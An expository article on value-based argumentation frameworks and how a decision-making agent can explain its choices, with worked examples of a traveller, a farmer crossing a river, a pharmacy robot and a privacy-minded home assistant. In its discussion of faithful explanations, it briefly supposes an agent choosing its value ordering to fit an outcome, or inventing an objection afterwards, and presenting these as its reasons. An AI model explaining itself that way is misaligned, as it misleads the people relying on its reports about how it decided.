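# Explaining an agent's value-driven decisions through arguments

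## Value-driven choices, arguments and explanations

Value-based argumentation is a method in artificial intelligence that represents a choice between actions as a conflict between reasons. Each reason appeals to a value the chooser holds, such as safety, comfort or autonomy. An agent that chooses this way can explain its decision by presenting the reasons for each option and the ranking of values that put one option ahead. Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed much of the theory from 2002 onwards. They and their colleagues have applied it to legal disputes, medical treatment and online consultation about government policy.

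In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) use the running example of a traveller who has to be in Paris for a conference and takes the train because it is pleasanter, although the plane would be quicker. They point out that someone who favours the plane can go on disagreeing with her, but neither can deny that the other has a reason. Her conclusion has to be something like "the train, because it is pleasanter, even though the plane is quicker". Much of the theory tries to make that "even though" precise.

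### Arguments and attacks

An *argument*, in the sense that matters here, is a reason for doing or not doing an action, or for believing a fact, that other arguments can attack. The traveller has two:

- Train: take the train, because that promotes comfort.
- Plane: take the plane, because that promotes speed.

She cannot do both, so Train attacks Plane and Plane attacks Train. An *attack* is only a conflict. It leaves open which side wins.

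*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way to work out which arguments to accept. It uses only a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which, and ignores their content. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that a set S defends. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. For a finite set of arguments, it can be found by accepting every argument that has no attacker, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, accepting any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeating until nothing changes.

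In the traveller's case, Train and Plane each have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. Dung's own example is similar. Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was, so a sceptical reasoner concludes neither. Dung also defined a more permissive notion, the preferred extension, which is a largest set of arguments that can defend itself. "Preferred" here does not refer to anyone's preferences. The journey has two preferred extensions, one containing Train and one containing Plane, with no ground for choosing between them. Suspending judgement about Nixon is sensible, but the traveller has to choose in order to get to the conference.

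### Values and the rule of defeat

Her choice also depends on how much she cares about comfort and speed. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe values as social or personal goods that are desirable in themselves, and they warn against treating a value as a number that measures an argument's strength or probability. Values also differ from goals. Her goal is to be in Paris, which Train and Plane achieve equally well, but they differ in how she gets there. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, add that values carry over from one situation to another and that people rank them by importance, a ranking called the *value ordering*.

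Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, a conference paper of 2002, put values into Dung's scheme, and a year later Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gave the definition that later work has mostly used. A *value-based argumentation framework* has five parts, ⟨A, R, V, val, P⟩:

- A is a finite set of arguments, here Train and Plane.
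- R is the set of attacks between them. No argument attacks itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values, here comfort and speed.
- val is a map that gives each argument one value, so val(Train) = comfort and val(Plane) = speed.
- P is the set of possible value orderings. Bench-Capon calls them "audiences", for reasons that go back to the philosopher Chaim Perelman.

The 2002 version had a single ordering of values, which the later version replaced with the set P. One framework can therefore represent many people who share the arguments but rank the values differently.

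Under a given ordering of values, argument X *defeats* argument Y if and only if X attacks Y and the ordering does not rank val(Y) above val(X). An attack therefore fails only when the chooser prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. It succeeds if the two values are the same or the chooser has no preference between them. One then computes the grounded extension using only the successful attacks.

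| Value ordering | Attacks that succeed | Grounded extension | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Train on Plane, Plane on Train | empty | none |
| Comfort above speed | Train on Plane | {Train} | train |
| Speed above comfort | Plane on Train | {Plane} | plane |

Reversing the ordering reverses the choice, even when the facts, arguments and attacks stay the same. For the traveller who prefers comfort, Plane is the *defeated alternative*, an available action whose supporting argument lost. The plane is still faster, but its speed does not decide the choice because she ranks speed below comfort. That is also her answer to the question "why the train rather than the plane?" Philosophers and computer scientists call an answer of this form a *contrastive explanation*.

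An ordering of values does not include amounts, though. If comfort ranks above speed, Train wins whether the train takes an hour or a day longer, as long as nobody adds another argument. Most travellers do not decide this way. An agent that weighs an hour of delay against a degree of comfort needs more than a ranking, and an explanation that cites only the ranking would misdescribe how it decides.

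Bench-Capon proved that if the ordering ranks all the values, and no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments that share one value, then there is exactly one preferred extension and it is not empty. It is also the grounded extension. Any cycle must contain at least two values, so at some point an argument with the lowest-ranked value in the cycle attacks an argument with a higher one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. With no cycles left, Dung's scheme gives a unique result, and a program can find it in a number of steps proportional to the number of attacks.

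### Why people with the same facts choose differently

Perelman, whose background was in law, thought that logicians had neglected this kind of disagreement. He wrote that people oppose each other over a decision because they disagree about which ends to pursue and what weight to give them, not because "they commit some error of logic or calculation". Whether an argument succeeds depends on its *audience*, and two audiences may rank the same values differently. Bench-Capon's usual illustration is income tax. One side wants to raise it to promote equality and the other wants to cut it to reward enterprise. Each may accept that the other's policy would have the claimed effect, and that the effect is good, and still not change its position.

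The other philosophical source is John Searle's idea of *direction of fit*, which *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses at some length. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so a dispute about a matter of fact has a right answer, whereas people act to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and perfectly rational people with perfect information can want different ones. Atkinson and Bench-Capon support this with the US Supreme Court, where almost a fifth of decisions between 2000 and 2018 split five to four, even though the judges in each case had the same record and precedents in front of them. The statistic is suggestive at best, since judges also differ over how to read a precedent, and Perelman listed "the interpretation and characterisation of facts" among the things people argue about.

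Bench-Capon states that his framework assumes the parties agree on which arguments exist and which attacks which. Within the framework, leaving uncertain facts aside, they can disagree only about the value ordering. If they actually disagree about whether the train is more pleasant, an explanation based on the ordering will misidentify the source of their disagreement.

Some conclusions, however, do not depend on how the values are ordered. Bench-Capon takes a case from the legal literature in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of hers. The first argument is that Hal was justified because a life was at stake. A second, based on property, attacks the first on the grounds that he infringed Carla's rights. A third, also based on property, attacks the second on the grounds that Hal has not infringed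 her rights if he compensates her. If life ranks above property, the second argument's attack fails because the first rests on a higher value. If property ranks above life, that attack would succeed, but the third argument defeats the second, since the two share a value. Hal was justified under both orderings, so Bench-Capon calls the conclusion *objectively acceptable*. An agent can defend such a conclusion without knowing how the listener ranks the values.

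Checking whether a conclusion has this property can take a lot of computation. There are six ways to order three values and more than three and a half million ways to order ten. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a proof that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of values grows. This difficulty does not arise in typical examples, which have only two or three values.

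### Facts outrank values

Suppose there is a train strike. The traveller still prefers comfort to speed, and the train would still be more comfortable if it ran. To represent the strike, Bench-Capon and Atkinson add the argument that no trains are running today. This argument, Strike, attacks Train. They label it with a special value, truth, and require every ordering of values to rank truth highest.

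The grounded extension is now {Strike, Plane}. Nothing attacks Strike, so it is in. Strike defeats Train because truth outranks comfort, and Train was the only argument against Plane, so Plane is in as well. She therefore flies, although her preferences have not changed. If she could rank comfort above truth, the attack from Strike would fail, Train would win, and she would wait for a train that is not running. Requiring truth to rank first excludes this kind of wishful thinking. The requirement follows from direction of fit, since her desires can properly influence what she does but have no bearing on whether the trains are running.

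The requirement stops a value from overriding a fact, but it does not check that an argument labelled "truth" is true, so a mistaken report of a strike would put her on the plane just as a real one would. Facts can also conflict. If the timetable shows trains running, that argument attacks Strike and Strike attacks it back. Both carry the value truth, so both attacks succeed and the grounded extension is empty again. There is then no verdict on the strike, and therefore none on the train or the plane. Bench-Capon advises settling the factual dispute before trying to persuade anyone with arguments about values. An agent on a deadline may not be able to do this, and then it needs a further rule for acting under uncertainty, which it ought to mention in its explanation.

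### Assumption-based argumentation

So far the arguments have been indivisible. *Assumption-based argumentation*, a formalism from the 1990s, builds them from rules, assumptions and, for each assumption, a *contrary*, the statement that counts against it. An argument is a chain of rules leading from some assumptions to a conclusion, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. For the journey, a rule might say that taking the train when trains are running gives a comfortable trip. "I take the train" and "trains are running" are assumptions, and the contrary of the second is "trains are not running". A known strike enters as a rule with no conditions that concludes "trains are not running". Because this attack targets a specific assumption, an explanation can identify exactly what went wrong. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* notes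 that nothing can attack an argument that rests on no assumptions, so a fact entered in this way is safe from attack without any special value called truth. Preferences between comfort and speed need extra work, and *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, by Čyras, Fan and colleagues, surveys ways of encoding them in the rules or extending the formalism. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) applies the approach to ethical choices.

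### Trace, justification and faithful explanation

An agent that has computed a grounded extension could offer several different things when someone asks it why it did what it did, and they are easy to confuse. A fuller version of the journey, also from Bench-Capon and Atkinson, pulls them apart. Katie and Trevor are both going to Paris, and travelling alone is boring, so company becomes a third value. There are six arguments:

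- Katie by train, for her comfort
- Katie by plane, for her speed
- Trevor by train, for his comfort
- Trevor by plane, for his speed
- both by train, for company
- both by plane, for company

Arguments attack each other when they support incompatible travel plans. Katie, who strongly dislikes flying, ranks comfort first, then company, then speed. Trevor ranks company first, then speed, then comfort. Either both have company or neither does, so the two rankings are joined at that value. In the combined ranking, Katie's comfort is above company, and company is above all the other values.

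A *trace* is the record of the computation. Here it runs:

1. "Katie by train" has no successful attacker, so it is in. It defeats "Katie by plane" and "both by plane".
2. "Both by train" has lost its only successful attacker, so it is in. It defeats "Trevor by plane".
3. "Trevor by train" now has no attacker left, so it is in.

Everybody takes the train. The trace is accurate, and a programmer checking the agent would want it, but it is a poor answer to give Trevor because it does not separate the steps that mattered from the rest.

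A *justification* is a set of reasons that would make the choice acceptable to the person who hears them. Bench-Capon's example is a judge, who must supplement the verdict with an argument meant to convince the parties, fellow judges and the public. He says the judge's preference should be "rational, or at least capable of rationalization", so the argument need not be what led the judge to the verdict. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that persuasion depends on the listener's ordering of values rather than the speaker's, so speakers may have to leave out the arguments that convinced them. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe how, in the 1980s, British Conservatives defended income tax cuts for high earners to their own party conferences on grounds of fairness, and to the country at large on the ground that the benefits would trickle down. Either argument might justify the policy to somebody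 without being the reason for it. An argument that succeeds within a framework is also justified only in a limited sense, since it has survived only the objections somebody thought to include. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* describes a walker who snatches a piece of lasagna from his friends on the basis of "who cares about the others", and calls his decision "dialectically (although possibly not ethically) justified".

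A *faithful explanation* states the reasons that produced the decision. An argument can be in the grounded extension without being part of a faithful explanation, even when the agent decided by computing that extension. For example, "Trevor by train, for his comfort" is in the grounded extension, so the agent could tell Trevor, "you are going by train because it is comfortable". That explanation is wrong, because Trevor would still take the train if that argument were removed and the extension recomputed. If "both by train, for company" were removed instead, he would fly. He is taking the train because Katie will not fly and he would rather not travel alone, and comfort is what he cares about least.

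An argument that justifies an agent's decision often played no part in making it. Suppose a booking program always buys the cheapest ticket, which today is for the train. A second program then takes the traveller's ordering of values, comfort above speed, builds a framework of two arguments and derives the train. Each step is valid, the ordering is hers, and she may be quite satisfied, but the first program chose the train because of its price. She would find this out if she told the program that she now preferred speed and it kept buying train tickets. Researchers test explanations for faithfulness in roughly this way, by changing the stated reason and checking whether the decision changes.

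Even a faithful explanation of this kind takes the value ordering as given, but the ordering may not have come first. Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider a variant in which Katie begins by ranking company above comfort. This leaves two acceptable plans, one in which both travellers take the train and one in which both take the plane. Once she sees that one of the plans puts her on a plane, she may decide that comfort matters more to her than company. They regard this as a normal part of reasoning, and for people it probably is. But an agent that must account for its decisions could adjust its ordering until the outcome looks acceptable and then cite that ordering as its reason. Every argument in the explanation would check out, even though the agent had chosen the ordering to fit the outcome.

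## Writing out the arguments for and against each action

The traveller example supplied the arguments for the train and the plane, but an agent has to write its own from a description of its situation and of what its actions would do. Anything it leaves out at this step won't affect the decision or appear in the explanation.

### A template for proposing an action

Most work on this problem starts from an *argumentation scheme*, a template for a kind of argument, with a list of *critical questions* for challenging it. The conclusion stands until one of the questions gets an unsatisfactory answer. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a scheme for action, roughly that if an agent has goal G and action A is enough to achieve G, then the agent ought to do A. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, objected that "goal" covers three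 things in this scheme.

Their example is someone in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia. He could explain catching the 1.30 train by saying that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires it. Each reason allows different alternatives. If he wants to be in London, he could drive there. If he wants to see his friend, he could say goodbye at Heathrow Airport. If his reason is friendship, a phone call and an apology might do.

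The scheme that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use separates an action's outcome, goal and value: in circumstances R, do action A, to reach new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V. S is everything that will be true after the action, G is the part of S that the agent wants, and V is the reason the agent wants it. Its seventeen critical questions are grouped by what they attack and keep their original numbers.

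| Under attack | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described (1)? Could they be (12)? Can the agent perform the action (13)? |
| The consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences (2)? Will they include the goal (3)? Are the consequences possible (14)? Is the goal (15)? Could other agents' choices lead somewhere else (17)? |
| The side effects | Does the action also demote the value it should promote (8)? Does it demote another value (9)? Does it promote another value (10)? |
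| The alternatives | Is there another way to the same consequences (5), the same goal (6) or the same value (7)? Does the action rule out one that would promote a different value (11)? |
| The value | Does the goal really promote it (4)? Is it a legitimate value at all (16)? |

A challenger can raise most of these questions in a weaker or stronger form. She might simply deny that the 1.30 train arrives by 4.15, or she might add that it arrives at five. Question 10 is unusual because a "yes" supports the action and casts doubt only on the reason given for it. If the man who went to London for friendship's sake also had theatre tickets for that evening, he had even more reason to go, but his explanation is less convincing.

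*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) also sorts the questions by when an agent has to settle them. The agent first decides which states, actions and values are relevant and what leads to what. It then works out which state it is in and what the other agents will do, and finally compares actions. Two agents who agree on relevance and on the facts will generate the same arguments, which are then evaluated in a value-based argumentation framework.

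### The model underneath

To generate arguments mechanically, an agent needs a model in which these questions have definite answers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted a state-transition diagram that Wooldridge and van der Hoek introduced in 2005, the *action-based alternating transition system*, and added values to it. The main parts are:

- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state q₀, where each state fixes which propositions are true
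- a set of agents, each with its own actions, and for each action the states in which it is possible
- joint actions, each consisting of one action by every agent at the same time
- a function τ, where τ(q, j) is the state that results when the agents perform joint action j in state q
- a function δ, where δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or =, according to whether the move from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it neutral

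Suppose τ(q₀, j) = q′. The agent has an argument for doing its part in j whenever some proposition changes between q₀ and q′ and δ(q₀, q′, v) = + for some value v. It has an argument against doing so whenever δ(q₀, q′, v) = − for some v. Many of the critical questions can be answered by searching the diagram. To check whether the action demotes some other value, a program looks for any w ≠ v with δ(q₀, q′, w) = −. To find another way of promoting v, it looks for a different joint action that leads to some state q″ with δ(q₀, q″, v) = +.

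Eight of the questions, numbers 2 to 4 and 12 to 16, work differently because they challenge the diagram itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate them with two agents who model the same situation differently. One agent recognises a proposition that the other does not, so it distinguishes states that look identical to the other, and it includes actions and values that the other's model lacks. An agent consulting only its own diagram cannot raise these questions, because it needs a second model, or a person who sees the situation differently, to compare the diagram with. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) extends the machinery to record when two agents differ over what counts as promoting a value.

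### The farmer at the river

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a chicken, a bag of seeds and his dog, in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken.

The model gives him four kinds of value. Losing the chicken or the seeds demotes the value of having them. Carrying something across promotes progress, and returning to an earlier state demotes it. Carrying something back demotes progress too, but to a lesser extent, and the modellers rank this smaller setback separately. Travelling with the dog promotes friendship. The farmer cares most about his possessions, then about progress, then about avoiding the smaller setback, and least about friendship. On the first move he has five options:

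| First move | Promotes | Demotes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row the chicken | progress | nothing | chosen |
| Row the seeds | progress | having the chicken | defeated |
| Row the dog | progress, friendship | having the seeds | defeated |
| Row alone | nothing | having the chicken, at least | no argument for it |
| Do nothing | nothing | progress | no argument for it |

The farmer has arguments for rowing the seeds and for rowing the dog, but each option loses to an argument that appeals to a higher value. Rowing the dog has two arguments in its favour, and the argument that he would lose the seeds outranks both. He could also row alone or do nothing, but nobody who holds these values has a reason to do either, so there is no argument to defeat. If someone asks "why not row the seeds?", the farmer can answer that the dog would have eaten the chicken. If someone asks "why not stay here?",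 he can answer that staying would demote progress and had nothing in its favour.

He then rows back alone. This promotes no value, but he does it because his other options, taking the chicken back or staying put, would leave him in a state he has already been in.

He now has the dog and the seeds on the original bank, and rowing either one promotes progress without demoting any value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon have him row the dog, since that also promotes friendship. This choice is sensible, but it does not follow from the rule of defeat. "Row the seeds, for progress" and "row the dog, for progress" attack each other and share a value, so each defeats the other. "Row the dog, for friendship" also attacks the seeds argument, but the attack fails because friendship ranks below progress. The grounded extension therefore contains no argument for rowing anything. Bench-Capon's guarantee of a unique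 result does not apply here, because it assumes there are no cycles of attacks within a single value.

The farmer also needs a rule that breaks a tie on one value by looking at the next value down. He rejects the seeds again, but for a different reason. On the first move, he would have lost the chicken by choosing them. Now they tie with the chosen option on his higher values and lose only on friendship, because they are worse company. Friendship is the value he cares about least, so an explanation that cited the ranking but left out the tie and the rule that broke it would be misleading.

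Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the farmer gets everything across by choosing the best next step each time, without looking ahead. But the modellers did some of the looking ahead for him. He later has to bring the chicken back, and he does so because they ranked a backward step as less harmful than repetition. They ranked it this way because, they said, a backward step might be on the way to a solution.

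### When other agents affect the outcome

The animals eat whenever they can, so the farmer controls what happens. Governments usually lack this control. In another example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, a government wants to reduce road deaths and can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists may or may not slow down, and slowing down may or may not reduce deaths. The modellers assign this second uncertainty to an extra agent called Nature.

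Speed cameras promote life and compliance with the speed limit if motorists slow down and deaths fall, and they help the budget if motorists carry on speeding. Either way, they intrude on privacy, which demotes freedom. Educating motorists saves lives but costs money. Suppose the government ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, and expects motorists to slow down. It installs cameras to save lives, because life ranks above freedom. It rejects education because budget ranks above life.

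If the government instead expects motorists to keep speeding, the same ranking still leads it to install cameras, but now for the money. An observer therefore cannot tell from the decision which forecast the government believed. A critic might say that money was the real motive all along. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave this criticism out of their framework because it challenges the justification, not the action. That is reasonable for choosing a policy, but it may be the most important objection when the purpose is to explain one.

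### Signs or degrees

The function δ records only whether a move promotes or demotes a value, but sometimes the amount matters. In the Ultimatum Game, an experiment from behavioural economics, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a finding that about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. With δ alone, a model would treat offers of 1 per cent and 45 per cent alike, since both promote the responder's money.

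Their model therefore lets money vary by degree, while equality and generosity are either promoted or not. It also gives the responder a threshold, and she feels insulted by any offer below it. A responder who ranks her own money above her contentment accepts an insulting offer, and one with the opposite ranking refuses it. The threshold sorts offers into insulting and not insulting, so that a ranking of values can be applied to them. An explanation such as "I refused because the offer was insulting" therefore depends on where the threshold lies as well as on the ranking. The farmer's two grades of lost progress serve a similar purpose.

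Morgan and Wyner surveyed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*. By their classification, about three dozen treat values as labels or objects, a dozen use functions that typically return a number, and four give values numerical weights. Labels allow short explanations, such as "comfort matters more to me". Numbers can express how much comfort makes up for a given delay, but the explanation then has to include the amounts and weights. The eldercare robot in a later section uses degrees, with a principle learned from cases.

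### Single actions or whole plans

The original scheme considers only the state that comes immediately after the action, a limitation that Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, set out to remove. Luo, Liao and Gabbay, in *Value-Based Practical Reasoning*, build arguments about whole plans, where a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the agent's goal. Their robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy and can get there in three ways:

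| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| Along the normal path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Along the normal path, over the crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | the robot's good condition |

The robot ranks safety first, then its own condition, then privacy. Each value that a plan promotes gives an argument for the plan, and each value that it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. The safety argument for the crosswalk route defeats both the argument about getting wet and the privacy argument for the second route, so the robot takes the crosswalk and walks through the water.

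Luo and colleagues prove that when one value ranks above all others, the method favours plans that promote it. However, one step that promotes a value is enough to produce an argument that the whole plan promotes it, and the same goes for demotion. A route with one safe crossing and five dangerous ones would therefore produce one argument for it on grounds of safety and one against it, as would a route with five safe crossings and one dangerous one. The two arguments share a value and defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains neither.

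The other difficulty is that there is no argument for taking the garden route to the pharmacy, because arriving there is the goal and does not count as a value. If this were the only route, the method would recommend no plan and the user would go without medicine. A modeller could avoid this by adding the user's health as a value that arrival promotes.

Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in *Practical reasoning using values*, collect all the values that each plan's actions promote and compare these sets. The method of comparison matters because they allow the ranking of values to be partial, so some values may not be comparable. In their example, a policy-maker dealing with farming and water ranks environmental protection above economic development but has no view on how either compares with workers' well-being. Suppose she compares plan X, which promotes environmental protection,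 with plan Y, which promotes economic development and workers' well-being.

One of their criteria requires every value in X to rank at least as high as some value in Y, and X is better by that criterion. Another requires each value in Y to be matched or outranked by some value in X. That criterion doesn't determine which is better, because no value in X matches or outranks workers' well-being. "I chose X because the environment matters more than the economy" is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it includes the criterion. The criteria also count only the values a plan promotes. In their model, subsidising fertiliser leads to poor water quality, but the comparison doesn't count this as a demoted value.

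A method that chooses whole plans can justify a step that looks bad on its own, such as walking into water, but only if the explanation covers the plan rather than the step alone.

### One ordering, or a reason for each person

In the pharmacy example one ranking decides everything, and the robot's condition outranks the neighbour's privacy without the neighbour having any say. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) start from the people an action affects. They follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if one can justify it to others on principles no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon counts only objections that people make on their own behalf, about effects on particular individuals rather than on overall welfare, and in terms anyone in their position could use.

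The framework represents such objections as arguments, in four steps:

1. For each person, value and relevant fact, a weight records how strongly the fact bears on that value from that person's point of view.
2. A reason enters the discussion only if its weight reaches a threshold, which can differ by person and value.
3. Rules connect the reason to a conclusion for or against the action, and they check that the person is entitled to raise it. If an action would injure one person, another cannot object on the basis of that injury.
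4. Each argument takes the weight of the one moral reason it contains. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, the heavier defeats the lighter.

Their example is a home assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, is talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to reveal it. The modellers consider two values, privacy and autonomy, and set every threshold at 2. The weights are:

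| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the threshold and is excluded. The smoker's autonomy reason passes, but no argument uses it, because the rule about autonomy covers only the person who would receive the information. Two arguments remain. The information belongs to the smoker, who considers it sensitive and has not agreed to share it, so the assistant should keep quiet (weight 3). The partner could make better-informed choices by knowing, so the assistant should tell the partner (weight 2). The first argument defeats the second, so the assistant keeps quiet. If the smoker had consented, another rule would have cancelled the privacy argument regardless of its weight, and the assistant would have told the partner.

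The agent favors privacy here because the smoker minds disclosure more than the partner minds not being told, so a faithful explanation has to mention whose reasons these were and how strong they were. The explanation "I value privacy more than autonomy" would be false, because the agent does not rank privacy above autonomy in general.

Weights also do not add up across people. If four other members of the household each had a claim to know with weight 2, the smoker would still win. This rule follows Scanlon and protects one person with a serious objection against many people with slight ones. It is harder to accept when many people each stand to lose almost as much as the one.

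The comparison assumes that the smoker and the partner use the scale in the same way, so that a 3 from the smoker means more than a 2 from the partner. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recognise that people could manipulate it, since a partner who claimed a weight of 4 would get the information. They expect that designers will usually assign the weights or infer them from context, but then the assistant is relying on a guess about what people would object to. They also concede that the link between heavier weights and Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection is still informal, and that the framework judges one action at a time. They support the framework with this worked example and do not test it with people.

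### Omissions and double counting

An explanation does not show which options the agent never considered. Atkinson and colleagues observe that an agent can consider only the options its designer gave it. The farmer, for instance, cannot tie the dog to a tree. If he could, he could take the seeds, then the dog, then the chicken, and finish in five crossings instead of seven. He explains that he left the seeds behind on the first trip because the dog would otherwise have eaten the chicken. This is faithful to how he decided, and every step in it is correct. The omission shows only when somebody asks "why didn't you tie up the dog?" and he has no argument for or against it. The honest answer is that he did not consider it, and making up an objection on the spot would give the impression that he had.

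A missing value tends to make an action look free of drawbacks. If the modellers left freedom out of the speed-camera example, the explanation would include no objection to cameras. With freedom included, the government can say that the loss of privacy is a pity but that lives matter more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon keep such outranked objections in the result, marked as ineffective, so an explanation can distinguish a drawback that the agent weighed from one it never represented. A missing value can also make an explanation focus on the wrong issue. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues note that their framework covers only the values it receives, and their example leaves out health. A partner worried about the smoker's lungs would be told that privacy had outweighed autonomy, with no mention of her concern.

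Counting one consequence under two values is harder to notice, and its effect depends on how the agent compares its options. Suppose a modeller records the two hours that the traveller saves by flying as both speed and productivity. An agent that adds up weighted degrees will give those hours extra influence. An agent that ranks values will count them at the higher of the two ranks. If the traveller puts productivity above comfort and comfort above speed, she now flies, although neither journey has changed. In the contractualist framework, too, one fact can give a person several reasons, and the heaviest can decide the matter. Counting a fact twice is sometimes legitimate, because one event can harm someone in two ways. A reader can look for double counting in a finished explanation by checking whether two reasons both disappear when a single fact changes. For example, both reasons in "It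 is faster, and it leaves me more time to work" depend on the same two hours.

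## Extracting the reasons for the chosen action and against the others

Once an agent has written out its arguments and computed the grounded extension, it has a complete record of its decision. The agent has to select from this record because it is usually too long to read and parts of it had no effect on the choice. Researchers have proposed several selection rules, which can give different reasons for the same decision. Adding a third way of getting to Paris shows how they differ.

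### Six orderings and two choices

Suppose the traveller who was choosing between the train and the plane could also go by coach. She keeps her arguments Train, for comfort, and Plane, for speed, and gains two more:

- Coach: take the coach, because that promotes economy.
- Late: the coach arrives after the conference has started.

The agent can travel only one way, so the arguments Train, Plane and Coach all attack each other. Late attacks Coach because the point of the trip is to be at the conference. Late states a fact, so it carries the value truth, which every ordering of the values ranks first, and no argument attacks it.

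The other three values have six possible orderings. For each one, the agent deletes the attacks that fail and computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph, which *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls the *defeat graph* of that ordering.

| Value ordering, highest first | Choice | Choice if the coach arrived on time |
|---|---|---|
| comfort, speed, economy | train | train |
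| comfort, economy, speed | train | train |
| economy, comfort, speed | train | coach |
| speed, comfort, economy | plane | plane |
| speed, economy, comfort | plane | plane |
| economy, speed, comfort | plane | coach |

The six defeat graphs are all different, but they lead to only two choices. She takes the train if she ranks comfort above speed and the plane if she ranks speed above comfort, wherever she ranks economy. An agent that knew only her preference between comfort and speed could therefore choose for her and explain the choice.

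Late defeats the coach under every ordering of her values, so Late is what Bench-Capon calls objectively acceptable, and the coach would never be chosen. The agent should therefore give her the arrival time as the reason. If it said instead that the coach lost because comfort matters more than economy, she would wrongly expect the coach to be chosen once she put economy first.

However, the last column of the table shows that the arrival time changes the choice only under the two orderings that put economy first. Under the other four, the coach would have lost on values anyway, so either its arrival time or its values would have been enough to reject it. The rules for selecting reasons differ most in how they handle cases like this.

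Two travellers who both take the train illustrate the difference. The thrifty traveller ranks economy first, then comfort, then speed. The comfort lover ranks comfort first, then speed, then economy.

### The winning argument and its defenders

The shortest explanation gives only the argument that supports the chosen action, such as "the train, because it is comfortable". This is a poor answer for the thrifty traveller, who cares more about money than comfort and will ask about the coach. In her defeat graph, Coach defeats Train, and Train survives only because Late defeats Coach.

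Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, explain an accepted argument by listing the arguments in the extension that defend it, directly or indirectly. For the thrifty traveller's Train, the only such argument is Late. Together with the supporting argument, it gives the explanation "the train, because it is comfortable and the cheaper coach would arrive too late".

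The explanation for why an argument is not in the extension lists the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain, and that the extension does not attack. For the thrifty traveller, the arguments listed against Plane are Train and Late. Train defeats Plane, and Late keeps Train in the extension by defeating Coach. Coach also attacks Plane, but it is not listed because Late attacks it.

For the comfort lover, the method returns an empty list, because nothing defeats Train and so it has no defenders. Train is undefeated because she prefers comfort to speed and to economy, but the agent applied those preferences earlier, when it deleted the attacks from Plane and Coach. Borg and Bex define their explanations on graphs without values, so a method that uses only the defeat graph loses this information. The agent has to keep the deleted attacks, along with the pair of values that made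 each one fail. It can then say "the plane is faster and the coach is cheaper, but comfort matters more to you than either".

### Replaying the dispute

A *dispute tree* presents the reasons as an exchange between two imaginary players. The proponent opens with the argument that needs explaining. Every argument that attacks one of the proponent's moves becomes a move by the opponent, and the proponent may give one reply to each. The proponent wins by answering every move without attacking an assumption that its own case relies on. The thrifty traveller's train gives a short tree:

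1. Proponent: take the train, for comfort.
2. Opponent: the coach is cheaper, and economy matters more.
3. Proponent: the coach arrives too late.

The plane does not appear, because its attack on the train fails. If she asks why she is not flying, the proponent opens with Plane and loses. In the deciding branch, the opponent objects that the train is more comfortable, the proponent replies that the coach is cheaper than the train, and the opponent answers that the coach arrives too late. The whole exchange makes sense, but the last move is about the coach, so an agent that reported only that move would give the coach's late arrival as the reason she is not flying.

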